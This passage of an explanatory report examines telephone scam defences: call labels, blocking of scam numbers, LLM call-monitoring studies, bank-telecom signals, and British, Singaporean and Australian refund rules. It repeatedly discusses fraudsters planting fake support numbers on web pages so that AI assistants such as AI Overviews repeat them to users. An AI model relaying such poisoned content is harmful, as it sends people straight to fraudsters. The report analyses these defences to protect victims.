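The 89% is harder to interpret because flagged and unflagged calls differ in more than the label. An unflagged call may come from a garage or a surgery with something to discuss, while many flagged calls would be short even without the label because people hang up on recordings. An average can also hide the most harmful calls. If 199 people hang up after ten seconds and one stays on the line for an hour, the average call lasts 28 seconds, but the one long call may account for all the money lost. Oddly, Virgin Media O2 gave the same 42% and 89% in 2025, when it had flagged about 150 million calls.

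The company could run a much better comparison with records it already has. Some customers' phones are too old to show the warning labels, and the same scam numbers presumably call customers with older and newer phones. If calls from those numbers are shorter on phones that show the labels, the labels are probably responsible, provided that the two groups of customers are otherwise alike.

A victim who dials a planted number sees no label, and the labelling method would probably not flag the number. The method treats a number as suspicious when it calls thousands of strangers, but a planted number makes few calls and receives many from first-time callers, as a customer service line does.

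O2's Brand ID service displays the name of a verified organisation when that organisation calls a customer, and more than 200 businesses had joined by 2025. The same register could show a verified name when the customer dials. The FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Robocalls* (December 2025) proposed making American companies pass on verified caller information, but also only for incoming calls. A register for outgoing calls would help most with banks, which are few and already take part. A customer calling a small airline could infer very little from a missing name.

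### Blocking the victim's call

Outbound call blocking stops victims from reaching known scam numbers. In July 2023, the Australian telephone company Optus introduced Call Stop, aimed at texts and emails that warn of a problem with a bank account and give a number to ring (Optus, 2023). Banks and their customers identify scam numbers, and Optus receives the list through the Australian Financial Crimes Exchange, which banks use to share information about crime. When an Optus customer dials a listed number, Optus blocks the call and plays a recording saying that the number has been reported for scam activity.

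The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Investment Scam Fusion Cell Final Report* (2024) describes the only measured trial. The centre, a government body, worked with banks and other firms to confirm numbers that fraudsters were using to sell fake bonds and term deposits. For three months it passed these numbers to Optus, which diverted 113 calls.

The centre estimates that this prevented millions of dollars in losses, because victims of these scams who reported a loss in 2023 had lost an average of about A$264,000. Nobody followed up the 113 calls, some of which may have come from the same person, and some callers might have backed out anyway. But if only eight people avoided the average loss, that would save more than A$2 million. The callers were probably also well into the fraud. The report describes one, David, who had decided to invest $300,000 and rang his "adviser" with a last question before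 making the transfer. He heard the warning, looked up the real institution's number, and learned that it had no record of him. So the estimate is plausible, though the trial had no comparison group.

That August, Optus made the larger claim that Call Stop had saved up to $250 million. Cyber Daily's *Optus says its anti-scam measures have saved Australians* (2024) gives no method for the figure. About 950 victims of fake bonds losing A$264,000 each would add up to that amount, and victims of ordinary bank impersonation usually lose far less.

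How much blocking achieves depends on speed. Suppose a number attracts calls at a steady rate for L days, enters the list after d days, and a share s of callers use a network that applies the list. The share of calls blocked is then:

share blocked = s × (1 − d/L)

In a hypothetical case where a fraudster uses a number for 100 days and every network blocks it after five, 95% of calls to it are blocked. If only a third of callers are on participating networks, the share falls to about 32%. A fraudster who changes numbers every seven days gets most of his calls even if every network takes part, because a five-day delay leaves only two days of blocking, which stops about 29% of calls.

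The National Anti-Scam Centre reports that fraudsters move to new numbers and explain the change plausibly to people they are already talking to, so it prefers a recorded warning to a silent block. It does not say how quickly they move. A fraudster who relies on AI answers is in a weaker position because he doesn't know who tried to ring him and can't ring them back with an excuse. He also has to publish new pages each time he changes number, while his old pages keep sending people to the recording. Blocking a number stops calls to it, whichever assistant gives it out, even if the AI companies do nothing.

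More networks now do this. Since August 2025, Symbio has played a similar warning when a customer dials a number linked to scams, and the financial exchange now shares its data with more telephone companies and a social media platform. In Britain, Virgin Media O2 says it blocks known scammers' numbers on its network.

There seems to be no dedicated way to add numbers found in AI answers to these lists. Optus gets its numbers from banks and their customers, and the 2024 trial also used reports from the public. When Virgin Media O2 warned about fake numbers in AI answers, it asked people to report them to 7726, the British short code for suspicious calls and texts. That depends on someone recognising the number as fake, usually after ringing it. Aurascape and the Dark Sourcery researchers knew of planted numbers before they knew of any particular victim. Most of the impersonated companies told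 the Dark Sourcery team that they could not fix the problem, but a telephone company could have fixed it.

It would have to check the numbers first, since a wrong block could stop customers from reaching an expensive but lawful travel agency. Optus' *Call Stop* page gives an email address for businesses that Optus has blocked in error. Numbers that scammers display on outgoing calls are a worse source for such a list than planted numbers, because a displayed number may belong to an innocent stranger. A planted number has to reach the fraudster for the scam to work.

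Blocking calls to scam numbers could also show, for the first time, what share of callers got the number from an AI assistant. Symbio is testing AI bots that answer some blocked calls and ask what they are about. When someone has just dialled a scam number, a bot could ask where the caller found it, while the caller still remembers.

### Software that listens to the call

A phone can also check for fraud using what the two people say. Software transcribes the call, and a language model looks for signs of fraud and warns the user. In principle this works whoever placed the call, and it needs no list of numbers. The obvious objection is privacy, because the strongest models run on a company's servers, which would receive conversations about people's money and health.

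Wang, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits All?*, tested both large models on remote servers and small ones that could run on a phone. Unlike much of this research, the test used real scam calls and real harmless calls, all in Chinese. The researchers published percentages, and all of them fit a test of 50 scam calls and 50 harmless ones, which gives these counts:

| Model | Where it could run | Scam calls caught, of 50 | Harmless calls flagged, of 50 |
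|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Remote server | 47 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Remote server | 48 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-MAX | Remote server | 48 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Remote server | 48 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4b, reasoning first | Phone | 50 | 21 |
| Qwen3-4b, answering directly | Phone | 25 | 5 |
| Gemma3-4b | Phone | 49 | 37 |

The small models either missed half the scams or flagged a large part of ordinary conversation. They date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Even the large models could raise many false alarms in use, because a model that raises none in 50 calls could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 6%. If one call in 1,000 were a scam, a 6% rate would produce about 60 false alarms for each real scam, and a 1% rate would produce about ten.

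Wang and colleagues then tested ways to use the large models without sending them private details. The best was to have the phone replace each name, account number or address with a word for its type, such as "NAME". Accuracy stayed between 94% and 98%, although Qwen2.5-MAX now flagged six harmless calls. Having the phone send only a summary cut accuracy to 86–89%, mostly because the models missed more scams. When the phone instead sent counts of how often personal details came up, accuracy was 53% at best.

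The researchers report that the replacement removed 100% of personal details. But they measured this with the same kind of software that did the replacing, so the check would have missed any detail that the replacement missed. Replacing personal details also wouldn't hide the subject of a call. Someone who discusses a debt or an illness still reveals it to the company that runs the model, even if not under her own name.

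The high scores also depend on which examples the researchers chose. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 2,742 real messages and screenshots, and the best two scored 64% and 65%. Many of the examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether something is a scam, and the models could also answer "uncertain". This made the task harder than choosing between two clear types of call, but it may be closer to the cases where a customer needs help.

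### Warning before the request for money

The models in Wang and colleagues' test appear to have judged finished transcripts, by which time a real victim may have paid. Lee, Sul and colleagues (2026), in *Vishing-Tactics-Bench*, ask whether software can see the harm coming. They took 5,645 scam calls in Chinese, written by a language model, and labelled each of the scammer's 35,340 turns with a tactic, such as building trust, applying pressure, gathering information, demanding money, or "evasion", which means isolating the victim from family, bank or police. After each turn, a model estimates

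h(t, k) = P(τ ≤ t + k | X, τ > t)

where τ is the turn at which the harm first occurs and X is everything said up to turn t. In words, this is the chance that the harm arrives within the next k turns, given that it has not yet happened. The models make separate estimates for information gathering and for the demand for money.

Lee and colleagues score the forecasts by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model ranks the dangerous moments above the rest. Guessing would score about 0.02 at predicting a demand for money on the next turn. A small language model trained on the calls scored 0.60 when given both the words and the tactics recognised by another program. GPT-4.1 mini, after similar training, scored 0.67 with the correct tactic labels but only 0.30 with the program's labels, which are all that a real phone would have.

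The paper also suggests protecting privacy by having the phone send out only the sequence of tactics, not the words. That version scored 0.08 on demands for money, so nearly all of the useful warning is in the words.

To measure how early a warning could come, the researchers let each model raise an alarm on at most 10% of the calls that never reached the harm in question. In 40 test calls, the scammer gathered information and later demanded money, the usual order on a fake bank line. The small model warned at least one turn ahead in 70% of these calls using the words alone, and in 75% (two more calls) with the tactics added. The trained GPT-4.1 mini warned early in 93% of the 27 calls that went straight to money, but in only 18% of those that began with information gathering.

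A 10% false-alarm rate would be far too high on a real network, but this figure doesn't measure false alarms in the ordinary sense. Every call in the collection is a scam, and an alarm counted as false if it went off during a scam that didn't reach a demand for money. Most people would want that warning. How often the software would interrupt a genuine call is unknown. Lee and colleagues say their method assumes something else has already identified the call as fraud.

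The calls are also tidier than real ones. The scammer speaks just over six times per call on average, whereas the man who called Marcia Smith stayed on the phone while she drove to the bank. Language models wrote the dialogue and labelled the tactics, and two of them agreed more closely (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than two human annotators did (0.69). The higher agreement may only reflect biases the models share. Real speech adds interruptions, accents and transcription errors, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their approach on real recordings.

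Neither experiment separates out calls that the victim placed, and fraud is likely to be harder to detect in those. A stranger who calls and asks for a card number is suspicious, but real and fake hotlines both ask security questions. A detector trained on unsolicited calls might therefore flag the real hotline, or learn to ignore these questions and miss the fake one. In the overcharging version of the travel fraud, the conversation may differ from an honest booking only in the price.

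Software could instead listen only for a caller asking the customer to move money for safety or to lie to her bank, since either request should make her hang up. It might miss many frauds, but it should rarely interrupt an honest call. Lee and colleagues' collection contains few examples to train it on, because demands for money and evasion each make up only 1.4% of the scammers' turns.

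## Defences that link the telephone, the bank and the AI provider

A telephone company can tell a bank that a customer is on a call while the customer is setting up a payment, without anyone listening in. British and Australian companies have begun to do this, and banks and Google have added other checks that connect a call to a payment. Most of these defences are designed for cases where the fraudster rang the victim, and at least one does not protect a victim who dialled a number the fraudster had planted.

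### Telling the bank that a customer is on a call

In November 2024 GSMA, the trade body for mobile networks, and UK Finance launched Scam Signal, which looks for connections between phone calls and fraudulent transfers, according to GSMA's *Mobile and Banking Industries Join Forces to Fight Fraud* (2024). When a customer starts an unusual or high-value transfer, the bank's fraud software queries her mobile network, which analyses activity on her line and returns indicators of fraud. The bank can then pause the payment, show her a warning or ask for further checks. The network looks only at records of activity on the line, not at what anyone says or who is on the other end, according to Telefónica's *Overview, use cases and case studies on the Scam Signal API* (2025). By December 2025 three of Britain's four big mobile networks offered the service, covering 85% of mobile users, according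 to GSMA's *Scam Signal API* (2025).

The published results all come from companies that sell the service or the software around it. Vodafone (2024) reported that scam detection improved by 30% after a three-month pilot with one British bank. A consultant at FICO, whose fraud software uses the signal, told GSMA that detection improved by up to 40%, depending on the use. Telefónica reports the largest figures, which it attributes to British banks: up to 41% fewer scams in progress, 44% lower fraud losses and 55% fewer false alarms.

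These percentages are hard to interpret. If a bank used to catch 50 frauds in 100, a 30% improvement could mean catching 65 or, if Vodafone meant percentage points, 80. Neither GSMA nor Telefónica gives the number of payments or describes a comparison group, and "up to" refers only to the best result. The 44% can't be typical of all APP fraud, because Britain's total APP losses rose by 19% in 2025, when the service was already running. It may be accurate for impersonation scams at one bank during a trial.

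Scam Signal's designers keep its indicators secret so that fraudsters can't work around them, so outsiders can't tell whether it reacts to calls that the customer placed. If the network reports only that the customer is on a call, the service should work when the customer has called a planted number. If it looks for an unexpected incoming call from a suspicious line, it would miss that call. A bank can ask about this under a confidentiality agreement, and it should, because it needs to know whether the service covers this kind of fraud.

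The Australian counterpart, Scam Indicator, is easier to assess. It lets Commonwealth Bank confirm whether a customer is on a phone call, according to Telstra, the telephone company that developed it with the bank. That description includes calls the customer makes as well as calls she receives. The system covers only people who are customers of both companies. In 2024 they extended it to landlines, which increased its potential coverage by 25%, according to CommBank (2024). Landlines matter because a victim may talk on one while she pays on a laptop or mobile, and a check on her mobile line would miss the call.

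### A warning on the customer's own phone

Google's defence uses the phone itself to connect the call with the payment. Android shows a warning when someone opens a participating banking app while sharing the phone's screen and talking to a number that isn't saved in their contacts, according to Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps*. The user can end the call and screen sharing with one tap, and has to wait 30 seconds before continuing. Google began with a pilot in Britain, extended it to most major British banks, and started pilots in Brazil, India and the United States.

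A planted support number is unlikely to be in the victim's contacts, so the warning should work whether the victim or the fraudster placed the call. The larger gap is that the warning requires screen sharing. In the composite case the fraudster only talks, so the phone would show no warning. If Google dropped the screen-sharing requirement, the phone would also interrupt anyone who opened a banking app to pay a garage while on a call with the garage.

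Google reports that the British pilot helped thousands of users end calls that could have cost them a lot of money. It doesn't report how many people saw the warning and continued the call, or how many of the calls were harmless. The 30-second pause is sensible, and HAT-Lab's results also support warnings that interrupt people. But the fraudster is still on the line during the pause and can explain the warning away, as the BazarCall operators apparently did with Microsoft's browser warning.

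Santander's app relies less on the customer's judgement. According to *New Nationwide call checker tool*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, the app blurs sensitive information and blocks banking actions when it detects remote-access software. To get past this, the fraudster would have to persuade the victim to close the software, and could then no longer see her screen.

### Asking whether the bank is really on the line

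A bank knows which customers its staff are talking to, and some banks now show this in their apps. Nationwide's app has a "call checker" under "more", which shows customers either the name of the employee they are talking to or a message that they are not on a call with Nationwide. Monzo and Starling have a similar display. Barclays customers can ask the caller to send a notification to their app, which an impostor can't do.

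All these checks would expose a fake bank line that the customer rang herself, but she has to think of checking, and she has little reason to doubt a number she dialled. Revolut's version suits this case best because, when she opens the app during a call, it automatically tells her whether she is talking to Revolut. Starling puts its display in the payment screen, which a victim has to open anyway. Neither helps with a fake airline, since the customer already knows she isn't talking to her bank.

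Monzo told Which? that since 2023 its customers had reported more than 18,000 attempted frauds that they identified with its call status display, which suggests people use it. The figure includes only frauds that customers recognised, so it doesn't show how many victims never checked the display.

Another Google feature, verified financial calls, covers only incoming calls. When an Android phone receives a call showing a bank's number, it checks with the bank's app whether the bank is calling, and hangs up if it isn't. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) names Revolut and the Brazilian companies Itaú and Nubank as the first participants. Banks can also register numbers they use only to receive calls, as with a "Do Not Originate" list, and the phone ends any call that displays one.

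Bank customers in Britain can ring 159, choose their bank from an automated message and ask its staff whether an earlier call was genuine. The service is run by the industry group Stop Scams UK and has 27 members, according to the group's *Six new brands join 159*. Its *What your membership delivered in 2025-26* (2026) reports more than 400,000 calls in the year, with daily calls up by 29%. It also calculates that if 1% of the calls each prevented a loss of £1,000, the saving would be £4.5 million. Nobody measured the 1% or the £1,000, so this figure is only an illustration. Staff could estimate the real saving by asking a sample of callers whether they were about to make a payment and how much it was.

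Nationwide goes further by taking on some of the risk. Members can ring a freephone line or visit a branch to discuss a payment before they send it. If staff approve the payment and it turns out to be an APP scam, Nationwide promises a refund, subject to its terms. It estimates that the service prevents £300,000 of losses a month. The promise gives staff a strong reason to ask careful questions, though a customer who repeats a fraudster's cover story could still get the payment approved.

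### Checking the name and holding the payment

Checks on the payment itself don't depend on who placed the call. Confirmation of Payee, the British name check, compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. The largest banking groups introduced it from 2020, and it soon covered about 90% of the relevant transfers, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026). It works well against a fraudster who falsely claims that an account belongs to the customer's builder. It works less well on a "safe account" call, because the fraudster can give the real name on the account and say it belongs to the bank's investigator. Cases of bank and police impersonation peaked in 2021, after the largest banks had begun using the check, although there might have been more without it.

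Since October 2024, British regulations have allowed a bank to delay a payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The delay gives the bank and the customer time before the money leaves, which matters because banks recover little of it afterwards. Frontier Economics found that sending firms recovered 16% of the value in cases that qualified for a refund. Several firms also have specialist teams that ring customers to talk through a suspicious payment, which the industry calls "breaking the spell".

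A hold on a payment helps only if something happens during it to disrupt the fraud. Marcia Smith's bank asked her what the money was for, and she gave the answer that the fraudster had prepared. A delay of a day or more would at least have made it harder for him to stay on the line. Monzo has an optional feature that may work better, because a friend or relative chosen by the customer has to approve large transfers, and the fraudster hasn't coached that person.

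| Defence | When it acts | If the victim placed the call |
|---|---|---|
| Scam Signal | The bank queries the network during a payment | Unknown, because the indicators are secret |
| Scam Indicator | The bank checks whether the customer is on a call | Should work |
| Android in-call warning | The customer opens a banking app while sharing her screen | Should work, but only with screen sharing |
| Verified financial calls | A call arrives showing the bank's number | Does nothing |
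| Call status in the bank's app | The customer opens the app or looks for the display | Exposes a fake bank, but not a fake airline |
| 159 | The customer dials it | Works if she dials it before paying |
| Name checks and holds | The customer makes a transfer | Work as they would for any other call |

### What a second signal adds

Fraud is so rare among payments that even a good alert is usually wrong. *Open Banking Payments & Fraud Monitor* (Delesalle and Davey, 2026) puts the rate across the British payments industry at about one fraudulent payment in 2,500 in 2025. Suppose, as an invented example, that a bank's alert catches 70% of frauds and flags 1% of honest payments. In a million payments, it would catch 280 of the 400 frauds but also flag 9,996 honest payments, so only 2.7% of its alerts would be right.

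Now suppose the bank also learns whether the customer is on a call, and that calls are in progress during 60% of fraudulent payments and 3% of honest ones, so that they are 20 times as common in fraud. If the two signals are independent, the odds that a payment with both is fraudulent are:

odds = (1 / 2,499) × (0.70 / 0.01) × (0.60 / 0.03) ≈ 0.56

Odds of 0.56 to 1 are a probability of 0.56/1.56, or about 36%. The bank would have about 470 payments to investigate instead of more than 10,000, so staff could ring each customer. FICO reports a similar figure for Scam Signal, a false positive rate of 3:1. In fraud detection this usually means that three legitimate payments are flagged for each fraud, so 25% of alerts are correct.

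| Payments in the example | Fraudulent | Honest | Share that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payments | 400 | 999,600 | 0.04% |
| Flagged by the bank's alert | 280 | 9,996 | 2.7% |
| Flagged, with a call in progress (independent signals) | 168 | 300 | 36% |
| Flagged, with a call in progress (related signals) | 168 | 1,200 | 12% |

The last row shows what happens if the two signals are not independent. They are independent if, among honest payments, those the bank flags are no more likely than others to happen during a call, and the same is true among frauds. That is doubtful, because banks flag large transfers to new payees, and people often make these while talking to a solicitor, a builder or a relative. If calls were in progress during 12% of the flagged honest payments instead of 3%, the bank would be right only 12% of the time. The signals could also overlap if the bank's alert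 already reacts to signs of a call, such as long hesitations in the app. The telephone company would then be telling the bank something it partly knew.

The base rate also matters. The industry figure of one in 2,500 includes card payments. For open banking payments, which another company starts from the customer's account with her permission, Delesalle and Davey give about one in 6,000. At that rate, the two independent signals would be right about 19% of the time.

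Requiring both signals also misses some frauds. In the example, 112 of the 280 frauds that the bank's alert caught had no call in progress. Most of these would probably be purchase scams, in which the victim is seldom on the phone. A bank would do better to show a warning when it has one signal and hold the payment when it has both. It could also measure the overlap by checking how often a call was in progress during flagged payments that turned out to be honest.

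### What the AI company could add

None of these defences uses information from AI companies, although some of it would be useful. OpenAI and Google can search their answers for a number that a bank has reported as fake, and see which pages supplied it and which other brands it was attributed to. A telephone company could block the number, and a bank could treat a payment as suspicious if the customer had recently rung it. The telephone company would only have to tell the bank whether the customer had rung a reported number, not which one.

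Some of the necessary connections already exist. In April 2025 HSBC, NatWest and Santander began sharing fraud information with Amazon, Google and Meta, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud*. These pilots belong to Stop Scams UK, which also reports that its members used telephone companies' data to identify more than 1,500 suspected mule accounts (accounts criminals use to receive stolen money) before the banks detected them, saving over £5 million. Neither source mentions phone numbers given in AI answers, but the same companies could share those too.

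Google runs AI Overviews, the Android software on many customers' phones and the link to banks' apps that verifies incoming calls, so it is unusually well placed to connect these defences. Banks register some numbers as never making outgoing calls, and these are mostly the lines that customers are supposed to ring. Google could therefore check a hotline in an AI answer against the numbers registered by participating banks. When a customer taps a number labelled as their bank's, the phone could also check with the bank's app that the number is genuine. Google hasn't announced either check, but both would work on a newly planted number that nobody had reported.

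### Who pays in Britain

When these defences fail, the law determines who bears the loss, which affects how much each company spends on prevention. Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of APP fraud up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. The sending firm normally has five business days to refund the customer and may deduct up to £100. It can refuse customers who failed to take enough care, unless they were vulnerable. The Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the rule, had planned a cap of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.

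The woman in the composite case would probably get most of her savings back. Customers are mainly required to pay attention to warnings, report the scam promptly, answer the firm's questions and agree to a police report. None of these requirements concerns where she found the telephone number. If the fraudster had used her password and code to move the money himself, she would have the older protection for unauthorised payments, which banks refund in almost all cases.

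The rule doesn't cover card payments, which have their own dispute process. It also excludes transfers abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most payments to an account in the customer's own name. It wouldn't have covered Marcia Smith's wire to Hong Kong or the cash she gave to a courier. A flight change sold at an inflated price would probably be excluded as a commercial dispute, even if the customer had paid by bank transfer.

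### Did the refund rule reduce fraud?

Frontier Economics, a consultancy, reviewed the rule's first year for the Payment Systems Regulator. It found that the monthly value of APP scams was about 21% lower than in April to December 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. UK Finance's figures for 2025 show a rise of 19%. Frontier Economics dates a scam by when the payment happened, while UK Finance dates it by when the bank closed the case, which may be more than a year later for an investment scam. UK Finance (2026) objects that Frontier's method leaves out slow frauds such as romance and investment scams. The objection is fair, but it matters less for a fake bank line, because victims of those scams usually find out within days.

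The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Frontier Economics relies instead on interviews and on the fact that fraud fell most where it had been worst. Among the five firms with the highest rates of outgoing fraud, the rate fell by 43% to 88%. Among the five with the lowest, the change ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because firms picked out for an unusually bad or good nine months will tend to move back towards their usual rates anyway. The interviews are more persuasive. One firm that hadn't previously signed the voluntary refund code called the new rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its fraud controls.

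Frontier Economics estimates that payment firms spend an extra £44–56 million a year because of the rule, which leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. But losses to international APP scams, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused the whole increase, and if slow frauds that victims haven't yet reported fell as much as the others, the net result would range from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. So the rule probably reduced the domestic transfers that a fake bank hotline would ask for, but its effect on fraud as a whole is much less certain.

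### Why published refund rates differ

Several refund rates are in circulation, and they differ mainly in which losses they count.

| Published by | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| UK Finance | 61% | All APP losses in 2025, including business and international payments |
| Frontier Economics | 65% | Confirmed APP scams over Britain's main instant transfer system, including many that the rule excludes |
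| Payment Systems Regulator | 88% | Losses in claims that firms judged refundable, October 2024 to March 2026 |

In an invented example, ten people each lose £1,000. Three send the money abroad or to a cryptocurrency exchange, so the rule doesn't cover them. Six of the other seven get a full refund. Refunds cover 60% of all losses and 86% of the losses that qualify.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that customers made about 438,300 claims in those 18 months and that firms judged 301,500 of them refundable. The 88% applies to the money in the refundable claims, so Computer Weekly is wrong to describe it as the share of customers who got a refund. It understates firms' compliance because it includes some amounts they don't have to refund, such as losses above the cap. In its summary of Frontier's review, the regulator gives another rate, 97% of claims within the rule. For a victim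 whose bank hasn't yet assessed her claim, 61% or 65% is the better guide to her chances. Those figures are averages, and Frontier Economics found rates from 21% to 94% at different firms, though some of the gap comes from how firms record their data.

### Singapore and Australia

According to Seers in the June 2026 Reuters report *Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect*, Britain is the only country that makes refunds for APP fraud compulsory. Singapore and Australia have instead tied payment to a company's failure to meet its duties.

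Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect in December 2024. A bank pays the victim if it neglected specified duties, such as sending alerts about transactions. If the bank met its duties but the telephone company neglected its own, such as filtering scam texts, the telephone company pays. If neither failed, the customer bears the loss. The framework covers phishing in which the victim types her details into a fake website or app. It doesn't cover details that she reads out on a telephone call, or payments that she makes herself. It would therefore usually not cover a scam in which a planted number leads to a conversation, unless the fraudster sent the caller to a fake website.

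Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, requires companies in designated industries to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams. Companies that fail face large fines and may have to compensate victims, but refunds are not automatic. The government chose banks, telephone companies and some digital platforms, including social media, messaging and paid search advertising, as the first industries. The framework covers more of the companies a scam passes through than the British approach does, and a telephone company that ignored a known scam number could be liable. But it might not cover a scam number that appeared in an AI answer, because the answer isn't a paid advertisement.

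### Whether any rule reaches the AI company

The British refund rule does not make AI companies pay, and Singapore's framework covers only banks and telephone companies. European regulators have concentrated on advertising. In December 2026 the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026).

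404 Media reports that a German court ruled Google can be liable for what its AI Overviews show, but doesn't name the court or describe the case. The ruling could matter most to impersonated companies, which, according to Dark Sourcery, said they could do nothing about false numbers. A company could ask a court to make Google remove a false statement about it. A victim who wanted her money back would have a harder case, because she would have to prove that the number came from an AI answer, which may have changed since. Google could also argue that the fraudster caused the loss. The ruling doesn't settle either question in other countries.

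### The argument over sharing the cost

Banks want technology and telephone companies to help refund fraud victims, pointing out that only their own industry does so although most APP fraud starts online or by telephone. UK Finance has asked for stronger duties on platforms that carry fraudulent advertisements, seller checks by online marketplaces, and a compulsory financial contribution from technology and telecoms firms. It repeated the call for stronger obligations in November 2026, according to Business Quarter. Ruth Ray, its director of economic crime, told Computer Weekly that platforms profit from fraudulent advertising. Reuters has reported that, according to internal documents, Meta projected that $16 billion of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Innovate Finance, which represents financial technology firms, also wants technology companies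 to help pay for refunds.

The banks have a better argument in Frontier's review than in the origin figures. Before October 2024, the firms that received stolen money generally paid nothing. Once they had to pay half, they strengthened their checks on incoming payments, and several said the new liability was a reason. An AI company that shared the losses from planted numbers might respond similarly.

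The argument about profit applies less easily to AI companies, because nobody pays Google or OpenAI to repeat a planted number, whereas a platform earns money when a scammer buys an advertisement. They can also argue, with some justification, that scammers deceive them too, that a bank has a chance to question the customer, and that a duty to guarantee every phone number might lead AI companies to stop giving any.

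Technology and telephone companies have mostly responded in public by offering to share data and tools. Three, BT and Meta joined Monzo and Lloyds in a Stop Scams UK statement about sharing technology, data and intelligence. The mobile networks can also cite Scam Signal, call labels and the blocking of known scam numbers. Ray wants the companies to contribute money as well. Meta did not immediately respond when Seers asked for comment. Google and OpenAI have mostly treated researchers' reports of false numbers as outside their reward programmes or impossible to reproduce, which does not address the question of cost.

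One workable compromise would make an AI company liable only after a bank had reported a false number to it. The company would have a short fixed time to remove the number from its answers, and after that it would share the cost of any refund with the two payment firms. No court would have to decide whether the first wrong answer was careless. The company would have a reason to deal with copies of the number on other websites and at the Internet Archive, because removing one page wouldn't end its liability. The rule wouldn't help the first few victims of each new number, and it would require the AI company to keep records of which answers contained the number.

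Britain's regulator may soon collect some of the information such a rule would need. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) planned to consult in December 2026 on requiring annual data about the platforms and services that fraudsters use most to reach victims of APP fraud, and to announce its decisions in May 2027. If the new data categories include AI assistants, banks will have to ask victims about them.
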